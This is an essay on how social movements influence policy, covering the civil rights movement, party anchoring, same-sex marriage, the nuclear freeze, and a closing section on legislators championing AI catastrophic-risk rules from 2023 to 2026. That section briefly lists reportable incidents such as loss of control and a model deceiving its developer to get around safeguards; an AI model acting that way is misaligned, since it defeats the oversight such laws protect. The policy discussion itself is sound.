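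Movements can also create opponents. In autumn 1966, Mississippi counties with sustained civil rights activity had an average of 151 black students in desegregated schools, compared with 72 in counties with occasional activity and 32 in counties with none. During the 1970s, after a 1969 Supreme Court decision had forced rapid desegregation, the counties with sustained activism instead had less desegregation in their public schools and more support for private segregationist academies. Andrews attributes this to white resistance, which earlier activism had strengthened, and to desegregation being left to local white elites, with activists excluded. The same movement did better on poverty programmes, where federal agencies had at first backed the activists.

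The Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s shows how a movement can recruit well and still do badly at elections. According to Amenta and colleagues, *Corn, Klansmen, and Coolidge* (2004), by Rory McVeigh, Daniel Myers and David Sikkink, found that the Klan attracted members by drawing a sharp line between "us" and "them", but that the same message reduced its influence on elections. Of the 54 analyses in the 2010 review, this was the only one about election results and the only one to find a negative effect.

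In 1924 the Klan backed William Gibbs McAdoo for the Democratic presidential nomination. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the 1924 Democratic National Convention Was the Longest and Most Chaotic* describes how the divided convention finally settled on John W. Davis, who lost badly to Calvin Coolidge. The Klan did win some contests. The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Second Coming of the KKK' explores the largely forgotten 1920s resurgence* reports that the Klan persuaded Oregon's voters to close all private schools to get rid of Catholic ones, before the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law.

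A later generation of the Klan seems to have had a lasting effect on voting. McVeigh, Cunningham and Farrell (2014), in *Political Polarization as a Social Movement Outcome*, link Klan activism in southern counties in the 1960s to Republican gains that lasted until 2000. They argue that conflict over the Klan broke up friendships and other social ties, and that people then formed new ones that reinforced their new party loyalties. So a movement can change which party wins without gaining much control over what that party does in office.

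### Winning over a party

A movement that wins over a party does not have to convert or replace officials one at a time. The political scientist Daniel Schlozman examined five American attempts to win over a party in *When Movements Anchor Parties* (2015). Organised labour formed a lasting alliance with the Democrats in the 1930s, and the Christian Right did the same with the Republicans from the late 1970s. The abolitionists after the Civil War, the Populists of the 1890s and the anti-Vietnam War movement failed to establish a place inside a party.

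Schlozman calls a movement an "anchoring group" when it becomes a central part of a party's coalition and shapes the party's priorities. In an interview with Mark Engler and Paul Engler, *How to Take Over a Political Party*, he contrasted these groups with the pharmaceutical industry, which works with both parties to protect its profits. An anchoring group instead offers one party its members' votes, or access to its money and networks. Brokers do much of the bargaining. They are mid-level figures with close ties to both the movement and the party, and they look for policies and candidates that both can accept.

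On this account, placing activists in a party is not enough. Veterans of the antiwar movement held senior positions in the Democratic Party for decades, but they brought no organised movement with them, and Schlozman says that many of them became the "liberal hawks" of the 1990s and 2000s. The labour movement and the Christian Right still had organisations that could deliver votes at the next election, so their parties had reason to keep listening.

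A movement has to make concessions when it allies with a party. In the late 1940s the labour movement expelled its Communist-led unions, which contained many of its most dedicated organisers, and the Christian Right accepted a lesser place than economic conservatives in Ronald Reagan's party. A movement inside a party also has to protect its allies, which makes it harder to attack them in public. Piven would object that labour gave up its power to disrupt. Schlozman replies that disruption works only at rare moments, and that once public attention moves on, a party can easily abandon a movement that has no place in it.

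Five cases can't establish how often the strategy works, and two successes in five is not an encouraging record. Schlozman also concedes that some movements have won a lot without anchoring a party. The campaign for same-sex marriage succeeded largely by changing how people saw gay couples, and he admits he might have advised the campaign against relying on culture. He recommends that movements anchor a party if they want to change the balance of political power, and work with both parties if they want one narrow policy.

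Even a successful alliance may deliver only part of what a movement wants. McCarthy's *Political Mediation and American Old-Age Security Exceptionalism* (2014) uses 7,401 documents from union and business archives to trace what labour gained from the Democrats on pensions. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of industrial unions, set up a political action committee in 1943. Tens of thousands of its local campaign workers turned out votes for Democratic candidates.

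President Truman helped unions win pensions from employers. In 1946 he seized the coal mines during a strike, and the settlement gave retired miners $100 a month. In 1948 the National Labor Relations Board, whose members the president appointed, ruled that a steel company had to bargain with its union over pensions. The next year, a board that Truman had set up recommended company-financed pensions for steelworkers. Before that board reported, 47 per cent of the contracts that unions renewed in 1949 improved pensions or other fringe benefits, and afterwards 96 per cent did.

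The same alliance did not win a comparable expansion of Social Security. The bill for one never left committee because Republicans and southern Democrats opposed it and most northern Democrats did not support it. Until 1970, each increase that Congress passed only made up for past inflation. The unions had helped elect Truman, who could direct federal agencies but could not make Congress pass a law.

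McCarthy argues that Truman acted because of the CIO's votes, not because he was generally pro-labour. McCarthy's evidence is a California farm workers' strike in the same years. The strikers' union belonged to the American Federation of Labor (AFL), which declined to endorse Truman in 1948, and Truman undermined the strike by extending and enlarging a programme that brought in Mexican workers.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Federal labour law excluded farm workers, so the National Labor Relations Board could not have ordered growers to bargain with them. The miners are also an awkward example of the CIO being rewarded, because their union had left it in 1942. The steel and car workers, whose unions belonged to the CIO, are better evidence that electoral work brought results.

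### What a study misses when it holds allies constant

If movements create some of their own allies, a common way of measuring their influence gives the wrong result. Suppose 2,000 towns are each considering a bill to replace lead pipes, and half of them have a residents' movement. The movement raises the chance of having an ally in office from 20 per cent to 50 per cent. The bill has a 40 per cent chance of passing with an ally in office and a 5 per cent chance without one, and the movement affects its chances in no other way.

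| | Towns with an ally | Bills passed there | Towns without an ally | Bills passed there | All bills passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 towns with a movement | 500 | 200 | 500 | 25 | 225 |
| 1,000 towns without a movement | 200 | 80 | 800 | 40 | 120 |

A researcher who holds allies constant will estimate that the movement has no effect, even though it raises the rate of passage from 12 per cent to 22.5 per cent. This method compares towns that have an ally only with other towns that have one, and towns without an ally only with other towns without one. With or without a movement, 40 per cent of bills pass in towns that have an ally and 5 per cent pass in towns that don't.

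The researcher has controlled for a mediator, and adding an interaction term does not solve the problem. Suppose the movement also helps existing allies, raising their success rate from 40 to 50 per cent. Towns with a movement then pass 275 bills, 155 more than the others. Of those 155, 105 come from the extra allies and 50 from the help the movement gives allies. A study that holds allies constant could correctly report that the movement makes a difference only where there is an ally, but it would miss the 105 bills that come from the extra allies, about two-thirds of the movement's effect.

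Controlling for allies can even make a useful movement look harmful. Suppose half of all towns have voters who favour new pipes, and either those voters or a movement is enough to elect an ally. Every town with an ally but no movement must then have favourable voters. If movements are equally common in towns with and without favourable voters, only half of the towns with both an ally and a movement will have such voters. If favourable voters also help the bill in other ways, it will pass more often in the towns with an ally but no movement. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would also have to measure voters' opinions.

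Leaving allies out of the analysis can also be wrong. In the table, 71 per cent of towns with an ally have a movement, compared with 38 per cent of towns without an ally. The same figures could arise if the allies took office first and encouraged residents to organise, and the movement then achieved nothing. In that case the estimate of zero would be correct.

Dates help to separate the two possibilities. A researcher can control for allies who held office before the campaign began, and count those who arrived later as a possible result of it. Madestam and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty because rain on one April day did not depend on who was in Congress, so they could estimate the movement's whole effect on the 2010 vote without deciding which allies came first.

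The size of this bias in the earlier studies depends on how much each movement influenced who held office. Environmentalists can account for only a small part of the Democrats' share of seats in Congress, so controlling for that share probably hid little of their influence in Giugni's analysis. His other measure of allies, politicians' supportive statements, is more vulnerable to the bias because he found that peace protests led to more such statements. The pension study would have the same problem with governments that Townsend endorsements helped elect.

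### How long it takes to create an ally

A defender of the mediation model can accept all this and reply that creating allies usually takes years. In Mississippi, more than a decade passed between the Voting Rights Act and the main gains in black officeholding. Schlozman traces the threat to *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, to a decades-long Republican project. The Tea Party needed only about eighteen months to affect an election, but it worked within a party that already shared many of its aims.

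The election calendar alone can cause a long delay. Suppose a state senate has 40 members, 10 of whom support the pipe bill, and a third of the seats are up for election every two years. The residents need 21 votes. If they replace three opponents at each election, which would be impressive, they will have 19 supporters after three elections and a majority only after the fourth. Until then, the senate's composition limits what they can achieve, however many people they recruit.

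Electoral rules also affect how many allies a movement can elect with its votes. Under proportional representation, a new party with 8 per cent of the vote can win about 8 per cent of the seats, and many European environmentalists entered parliament this way. The same party could win no seats in American congressional elections if its voters were spread evenly across the country. American movements mostly have to work through the existing parties, so the rules for choosing candidates matter. Amenta and colleagues cite a study by Green and others that found the Christian Right's electoral results across states depended more on how open the parties' nominations were than on how much support the movement had.

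A study of one year's vote can therefore treat party control as fixed, but over thirty years the movement may have helped produce it. A movement that needs a law before the next election has to work with the officials already in office. It can try to win them over or threaten their seats, but the threat will only work on those who think they could lose.

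## What movements can do when those in power are unsympathetic

Theorists disagree about what a movement should do when the officials in power oppose it. Suppose the residents campaigning against lead pipes face a governor who has promised to veto any pipe bill. Under the mediation model, they should escalate to assertive action, such as backing the governor's opponent or putting the issue on the ballot. The joint-effect model implies that they will gain little without allies and public support, so they should work on public opinion and wait for a more sympathetic governor. Piven and Cloward would tell them to stop paying their water bills, preferably when the governor is unsure of re-election.

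The wrong strategy can do harm. A failed ballot campaign may exhaust volunteers and provoke opponents, but residents who wait keep drinking unsafe water.

### Three kinds of unfavourable setting

The best response depends on what is blocking the movement. A hostile government can replace the residents' pipes but does not want to. The residents can make refusal risky at the next election, as the Townsend movement did in Republican-run California, or they can take their demand to cities, courts or voters.

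If the water agency is weak or missing, electing a friendly governor will not be enough, because a law on pipes has little effect when nobody inspects them or hires contractors. The residents also need a law that creates an agency, funds it or lets citizens sue. American laws against job discrimination gave workers legal remedies and set up the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Amenta and colleagues note that the commission brought the civil rights movement resources and legitimacy.

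People who can't vote are in the hardest position, since they can't threaten officials with defeat and may never see a more sympathetic government elected. They can try to win the right to vote first, or appeal to people elsewhere who have power over their rulers, as the Selma marchers appealed to Congress and to viewers outside the South.

### Same-sex marriage in courts, states and ballots

In 1990, three same-sex couples in Hawaii wanted to challenge the state's refusal to let them marry. Soskis (2018), in *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*, recounts that the American Civil Liberties Union and Lambda Legal, a gay rights law organisation, turned the case down. The couples found a local lawyer, and in 1993 Hawaii's supreme court ruled that the state had to show a compelling interest to justify its ban.

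Opponents of same-sex marriage responded in the legislatures. Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act in 1996, and by 2000 thirty states had passed laws against recognising such marriages. After the Massachusetts high court ruled for same-sex couples in 2003, opponents also turned to ballot measures. In November 2004, according to Bridgespan, a nonprofit consulting firm, 11 states adopted constitutional bans by an average vote of 70 to 30.

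BuzzFeed News' *The 2005 Decision To Go Forward With The Fight For Marriage Equality* (2015) describes how ten organisations then agreed on a plan, at a time when the campaign's future was in doubt. The plan, *Winning Marriage* (2005), aimed for the following within 15 to 20 years:

- marriage in 10 states
- civil unions, with nearly all the same state rights, in 10
- more limited protections in another 10
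- friendlier attitudes or local laws in the remaining 20.

Nationwide same-sex marriage could follow about five years later. The organisations would start in states where they were most likely to win and where opponents would find it hardest to amend the constitution. They would try to lose as few court cases as possible, and leave Congress and the Supreme Court until late. The Supreme Court had already turned away a same-sex couple in 1972, according to Freedom to Marry's *The Roadmap to Victory*. In 2009, when five states had same-sex marriage, the ACLU's *Make Change, Not Lawsuits* still advised couples to marry if they wished but not to sue, because most lawsuits would "likely set us all back".

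The movement won ballot contests in Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington in 2012. In June 2015, only ten years after the plan, the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. Courts had let the movement bypass legislatures that would not have passed a bill, although voters could still overturn a state court's ruling by amending the state constitution.

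The plan deserves less credit than this result suggests. People outside the main organisations brought the Hawaii case, and other outsiders later led the federal challenge to California's 2008 ban. Most of the states that allowed same-sex marriage by early 2015 did so because of federal court rulings, which the planners had not wanted to risk seeking so soon. Public attitudes were also changing quickly. The planners wrote that both sides had seen the same polls and believed time favoured the movement, so Burstein could argue that judges and voters were only following public opinion. But the planners also thought that changes in the law were helping to change attitudes. Soskis thinks the campaign probably would not have won so much so quickly without its donors' money, but is less sure whether it would have won eventually.

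The case is consistent with both theories. The organisations escalated in favourable states, as the mediation model implies they should, while they worked on public opinion and held back at the federal level, as the joint-effect model would imply.

### Backlash

Some legal scholars think court rulings ahead of public opinion set a cause back by mobilising its opponents and weakening moderates. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, tested whether advances in gay rights turned the public against gay people. Bishin (2016), in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, reports that they found no evidence of this with same-sex marriage, even among evangelicals. Their later book, *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, argues that what looked like a public backlash was leaders, mainly white evangelicals, organising existing opposition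 for political ends.

The state bans were still real losses. Opponents only had to put the question to voters, because a majority already opposed same-sex marriage. The bans took little from couples who already could not marry, but many also ruled out civil unions, and a constitutional amendment is harder to repeal than an ordinary law. The 2005 planners feared that if 30 or 35 states adopted bans, the movement would have to get many of them repealed before it could turn to the federal government.

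The cause of such losses affects what a movement should do. A movement would be wise to hold back everywhere if each victory made the public more hostile, but if organised opponents are responsible, it can go ahead where they have no easy way to reverse its gains. The finding on marriage may not apply to other issues, though. In Andrews's study of Mississippi, white resistance to school desegregation was stronger where civil rights activism had been sustained.

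### The nuclear freeze under Reagan

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and began a large nuclear build-up. Members of his administration talked openly about fighting a nuclear war, and the campaign for a freeze grew rapidly.

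The Arms Control Association counts more than 200 city councils and nine state legislatures that endorsed the freeze in 1982. That June, demonstrators filled New York's Central Park. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, puts the crowd at nearly one million, while the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, a review of Maar's later book, puts it at about 750,000. That autumn, nine states with about a third of the nation's voters held referendums on the freeze, which passed in all but Arizona. It passed in California, Reagan's home state, by 52 per cent to 48.

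These referendums were less assertive than the pension initiatives of the 1930s, through which Colorado's voters could order their state to pay a pension. California's voters could only show politicians what they thought about producing missiles, because their vote could not stop it.

Congress seemed to respond. On 7 December 1982 the House voted 245 to 176 to remove $988 million for the MX, a new long-range missile (Voteview, *97th Congress > House > Vote 751*). The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* called it the first vote in memory by either house against a nuclear weapon. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*).

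The freeze resolution did not bind the president. During 42 hours of debate, opponents added a clause ending the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a reasonable time (Mackay, *The nuclear freeze resolution*). Reagan called the final version "greatly improved" but still refused to support it (Reagan Library, 1983). On 24 May, the House approved money for the MX missile by 239 to 186 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*). Only 157 of the 435 members had not voted for the freeze, so at least 82 of those who voted for the missile had supported the freeze three weeks earlier. The Senate rejected the freeze that November.

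Scholars disagree about whether the campaign affected arms control. *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) takes a middle position. Knopf, who had joined the movement as a student, concludes that it forced the administration into talks with the Soviet Union earlier than intended, but that protest had little influence on the content of negotiations once they became serious. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998), an earlier statistical analysis, found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control during the Cold War.

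In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner gives the antinuclear movement much of the credit for the treaties themselves. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner the White House had made "a huge effort" to counter the freeze. He also said the administration needed a credible arms control policy to get money for weapons. Congress eventually paid for only 50 MX missiles, a quarter of the number Wittner says the administration proposed.

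The first statement shows only that officials were worried, but the second links the pressure to a change in policy. The second statement is also fairly good evidence because officials are usually reluctant to credit protesters with influencing them, as Meyer observes in *How to Save the World*.

Griffith (2025) is more sceptical in *Dreams for a Decade*, a review of a book by Stephanie Freeman. The Reagan administration rejected a freeze and stationed new missiles in Western Europe. It then traded them away in the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet ground-based intermediate-range missiles. Griffith says the administration "never wavered" from this goal, known as the zero option. That goes too far, since Wittner reports that by March 1983 Reagan had agreed to shelve the zero option and propose equal numbers of missiles instead. But the treaty went well beyond a freeze, which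 would have left the existing Soviet missiles in place.

The dates also limit how much credit the American campaign can take. Reagan announced the zero option in November 1981, seven months before the Central Park rally, and officials linked it to protests in Europe. The treaty came six years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* argues that Reagan was following a personal vision he had held long before he became president. There is therefore good evidence that the freeze campaign brought talks forward, but much weaker evidence that it produced the treaties.

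The campaign failed to defeat Reagan in 1984. Maar blames this partly on politicians who used the freeze to win votes and then weakened it. The other cause was the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed missile shield that Reagan announced in March 1983, during the House debate. The proposal let the administration claim that it, too, had a plan to end the nuclear danger.

### Why military policy is hard to change

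Amenta and colleagues count military policy among the areas especially resistant to movements. Few officials control nuclear weapons policy. Meyer points out that state and local governments have no say in it, and that judges and even members of Congress have mostly indirect influence. Antinuclear campaigners therefore could not win state by state the way supporters of same-sex marriage did.

Campaigners on war and peace also have to address both elites and the public. Protest against the Vietnam War had only marginal influence. In a study that Amenta and colleagues cite, Doug McAdam and Yang Su argued that the movement could not threaten elites and persuade the public at the same time.

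Modest concessions can end a movement's pressure on the government. In Meyer's account, people stop protesting when the government appears to be managing the problem again, and arms talks give that impression. The 1963 treaty against nuclear testing in the atmosphere followed a large international movement, but the number of tests rose afterwards because the treaty still allowed them underground. The treaty did reduce fallout, so the movement won a real benefit without slowing the arms race.

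### Environmental groups on the defensive

A movement under a hostile government may already have laws worth defending. Bills can be blocked at many points in Congress, which makes it hard for a movement to win new laws but can also help it prevent the repeal of existing ones.

American environmental groups faced an unsympathetic administration in 1981. Congress had passed most of the main environmental laws in the previous decade, but President Reagan had appointed two critics of regulation, James Watt as interior secretary and Anne Gorsuch as head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The Sierra Club and its allies collected more than a million signatures for Watt's removal and lobbied against attempts to loosen the Clean Air Act. Congress left the act largely intact, then strengthened it in 1990.

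Environmental groups had less success with implementation, which Gorsuch controlled. The EPA lost staff and money and brought fewer cases against polluters. But the Clean Water Act allowed citizens to sue, and from 1982 the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups sued companies whose own reports showed illegal discharges. Movements can respond to weak enforcement this way only if an earlier legislature has given citizens the right to sue.

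In December 1982 the House held Gorsuch in contempt, by 259 votes to 105, for withholding documents about toxic waste sites. Gorsuch resigned in March 1983, and Watt resigned that October after making an offensive remark about the members of an advisory panel. The environmental groups had helped make both officials unpopular, but Democrats in the House ran the investigations, and Watt damaged himself with his remark. The groups' contribution is clearest in the lawsuits, because they brought cases that the agency had not.

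Amenta and colleagues want more research on movements that defend existing policies. Researchers who look for new laws or higher spending will miss a successful defence, because it leaves the law unchanged.

### Keeping an organisation alive

A movement with little to defend and no realistic chance of a new law can still keep going without mass support until circumstances improve. The sociologist Verta Taylor called this abeyance in her 1989 study of the American women's movement from 1945 to the 1960s, when the movement appeared to have died. She found that a small core had survived, chiefly in the National Woman's Party, which had campaigned for the vote before 1920 and then for the Equal Rights Amendment.

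The National Woman's Party survived by demanding a lot from a few members. Its leader, Alice Paul, kept tight control, and some members lived together at its Washington headquarters. Friendships and memories of the suffrage campaign sustained them when the political climate was discouraging. That closeness also kept the party small, and most members were white, well educated and well off.

The National Woman's Party won little in these years. The Senate passed the Equal Rights Amendment in 1950 and 1953, but with a clause preserving special laws for women, which the party thought defeated the amendment's purpose. The party had more success in 1964, when members lobbied Howard Smith, a Virginia segregationist, to propose adding sex to the job discrimination section of the Civil Rights Act. The House agreed by 168 votes to 133. The party had influenced the content of a bill that another movement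 had put on the agenda. It cannot take all the credit, because several congresswomen argued for the change and Smith may have hoped it would defeat the bill.

Taylor thought the party mattered more for what it passed on to the women's movement of the late 1960s, including experienced activists and the amendment. But that movement might well have arisen without the party, since more women were taking paid work and the civil rights movement had trained many new activists. We also can't tell from one surviving organization how often survival helps a later movement.

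Meyer, too, thinks movements have to last through periods when few people are interested, but recommends broad and inclusive coalitions. The National Woman's Party, however, survived by being exclusive. Exclusive organisations may be better at surviving, and inclusive ones at taking advantage of political opportunities. In the women's movement, newer organisations did most of the mass recruiting.

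### Signs that a movement has misread its situation

A movement that misjudges what is blocking it can use the wrong tactics for years. It is more likely to notice the mistake if it decides in advance what evidence would count against its view.

| What the movement believes | Evidence that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Officials are on its side | They support symbolic measures but not costly ones |
| Nothing can succeed yet | Outsiders win with a tactic it had rejected |
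| Its electoral threat is credible | Officials it opposes are re-elected comfortably |
| Public opinion is the obstacle | Opinion becomes favourable and officials still do nothing |
| A hostile leader is the obstacle | A friendly successor takes office and nothing changes |

The nuclear freeze campaign could have learned from the MX missile vote that many of its supporters in the House were weak allies. The gay rights organisations that declined the Hawaii case were too pessimistic about the courts, though they were right to fear what opponents would do next.

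A change in officials' language is harder to interpret. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". White House staff hoped this language would win over the freeze's supporters, while the conservative activist Terry Dolan complained that the peace movement had co-opted the administration. Campaigners had to watch budgets, weapons programmes and negotiating positions to tell who was right.

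Growing membership can also be a misleading sign of a movement's influence. Amenta and colleagues cite a study by Marie Cornwall and others, which found that the women's suffrage movement had no effect in the states where it had mobilised, because conditions there were good for recruiting but not for influencing policy.

A movement's problem may be how it is organised rather than the political setting. The Townsend organisation recruited members very quickly, but Amenta and colleagues note that it could not present coherent testimony to Congress and had too few lobbyists. A change of government will not help a movement that cannot supply a workable bill when friendly legislators keep asking for one.

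## Officials who have championed AI catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

AI catastrophic risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. A movement of researchers, campaigners and some AI company employees wants governments to reduce it, mainly by regulating frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. Until 2026 the movement had few officials to work with. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action within a few days in September 2026.

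A champion is an official who spends time and political capital on an issue by drafting, sponsoring or negotiating measures. Calling for action takes very little of either. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote that Congress should hold a special session on AI, but that post alone does not make her a champion. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is one by this test. He sounded much less alarmed than Luna and wrote that "we need AI to flourish", but he had already co-written a bill requiring companies to be able to shut their systems down.

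Sponsoring a bill can also take little commitment, as it did for many of the fair employment bills that Burstein studied. Members who draft a bill or negotiate its text therefore matter more than those who only add their names.

### Early efforts, 2023 and 2024

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the subcommittee that questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023. That September they published a framework for a law that would require developers of powerful general-purpose models to get a license from an independent body and would let people harmed by AI sue. The framework was only a short outline, and they did not turn the licensing plan into a bill at the time. Their work still narrowly meets the test for championing the issue, because they negotiated a common position across party lines.

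In December 2024, five senators led by Utah Republican Mitt Romney introduced a bill on the risk that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. Romney retired from the Senate at the same time, so the issue lost one of its few Republican champions.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden acted without Congress by signing an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law giving presidents power over industry. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not let the government block a model. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute, which tested models with the companies' agreement.

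Two days after Biden's order, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also founded a government institute to test such models. Although he championed the issue, he chose not to propose a law because he thought it was too early to regulate. He lost office in July 2024.

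Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, made the first serious attempt in the United States to pass a binding law on catastrophic AI risk. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued violators.

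SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting. Newsom and Wiener belonged to the same party, which also had large majorities in both houses, so having a friendly party in power was not enough to make the bill law.

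Eight other Democrats, all members of Congress from California, also asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. They included Scott Peters and Ro Khanna. By 2026 Peters had joined the sponsors of a federal bill on frontier AI, and Khanna was calling for safety standards agreed with China. They had not necessarily changed their minds about state regulation, since the federal bill would have overridden state laws.

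### Losses in Washington and laws in the states, 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. The administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more emphasis on competitiveness.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version of this moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium.

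That roll call is a very poor measure of how many senators championed AI catastrophic risk. Blackburn wanted to protect laws on children's safety and on AI imitations of musicians, and other senators objected to the federal government overriding the states on any issue. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had promoted the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. The vote mattered to the movement mainly because it left state legislatures free to regulate AI.

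Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down or forbid them to release a dangerous one. Newsom's veto helped shape the content of the new law, and Wiener drew on a report by experts whom Newsom convened after the veto.

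New York went through a similar bargain. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly, and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since enacted its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bores and Wiener both ran for the US House in 2026.

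Senators Hawley and Blumenthal followed up their interest in frontier models by introducing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers to submit systems above a threshold of computing power to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. Introducing the bill clearly passes the champion test. A year later, they were still asking their leaders for a vote on it.

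By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to override the state laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Union, by contrast, already had a binding law. Under its AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" have had to assess and reduce that risk since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, were champions by the same test, although most of the Act concerns other risks. In the United Kingdom, the Labour government that succeeded Sunak promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most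 powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. It kept Sunak's testing institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute.

### Bipartisan bills before the September warnings

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a federal AI bill that overrode state laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's AI model Mythos, announced in April 2026, motivated her to support the bill.

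They published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not regulate how companies develop models.

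The draft counted a risk as "catastrophic" if it involved more than 50 people killed or hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A bad cyberattack could do that much harm without anyone losing control of an AI system. A member of Congress could therefore support the bill while thinking human extinction was far-fetched, which probably made it easier to find sponsors in both parties.

Trahan's part in the bargain drew opposition from groups that wanted stronger AI safety rules. They attacked the override of state laws, and one of them advertised against it in her home state. To win a Republican partner, she had accepted a provision that many of the issue's supporters disliked, which went further than a statement of concern.

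On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin and three other original cosponsors. Its duties would grow with the developer's size and include independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the auditors and receive reports of "critical safety incidents". These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June draft.

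The Commerce Secretary could also order a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally. In exchange, states could not pass new laws on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for frontier AI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another commentary, sets out both provisions. The emergency power made the bill considerably stronger than any of the three state laws, which rely mainly on disclosure.

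Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced their "kill switch" bill at about the same time. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Companies would also have to report incidents and keep forensic records of them, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office.

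By the end of July, both houses had bipartisan bills with real powers in them, but the sponsors mostly lacked the power to schedule votes. Obernolte and Trahan, for example, sat on the right House committee and could negotiate a bill, but IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that neither held a leadership role there.

### September 2026

In the second week of September, when the House was about to leave for a six-week recess, current and former employees of AI companies issued warnings that alarmed Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would not act before the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

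Several members who spoke up had already been working on the issue. Hawley and Blumenthal renewed their request for a vote, and Lieu promoted the kill switch bill. On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a letter urging House leaders to advance AI legislation. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists ten signers, three of them Republicans: Obernolte, Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. Fitzpatrick's signature shows support, but he would have to work on a bill to count as a champion.

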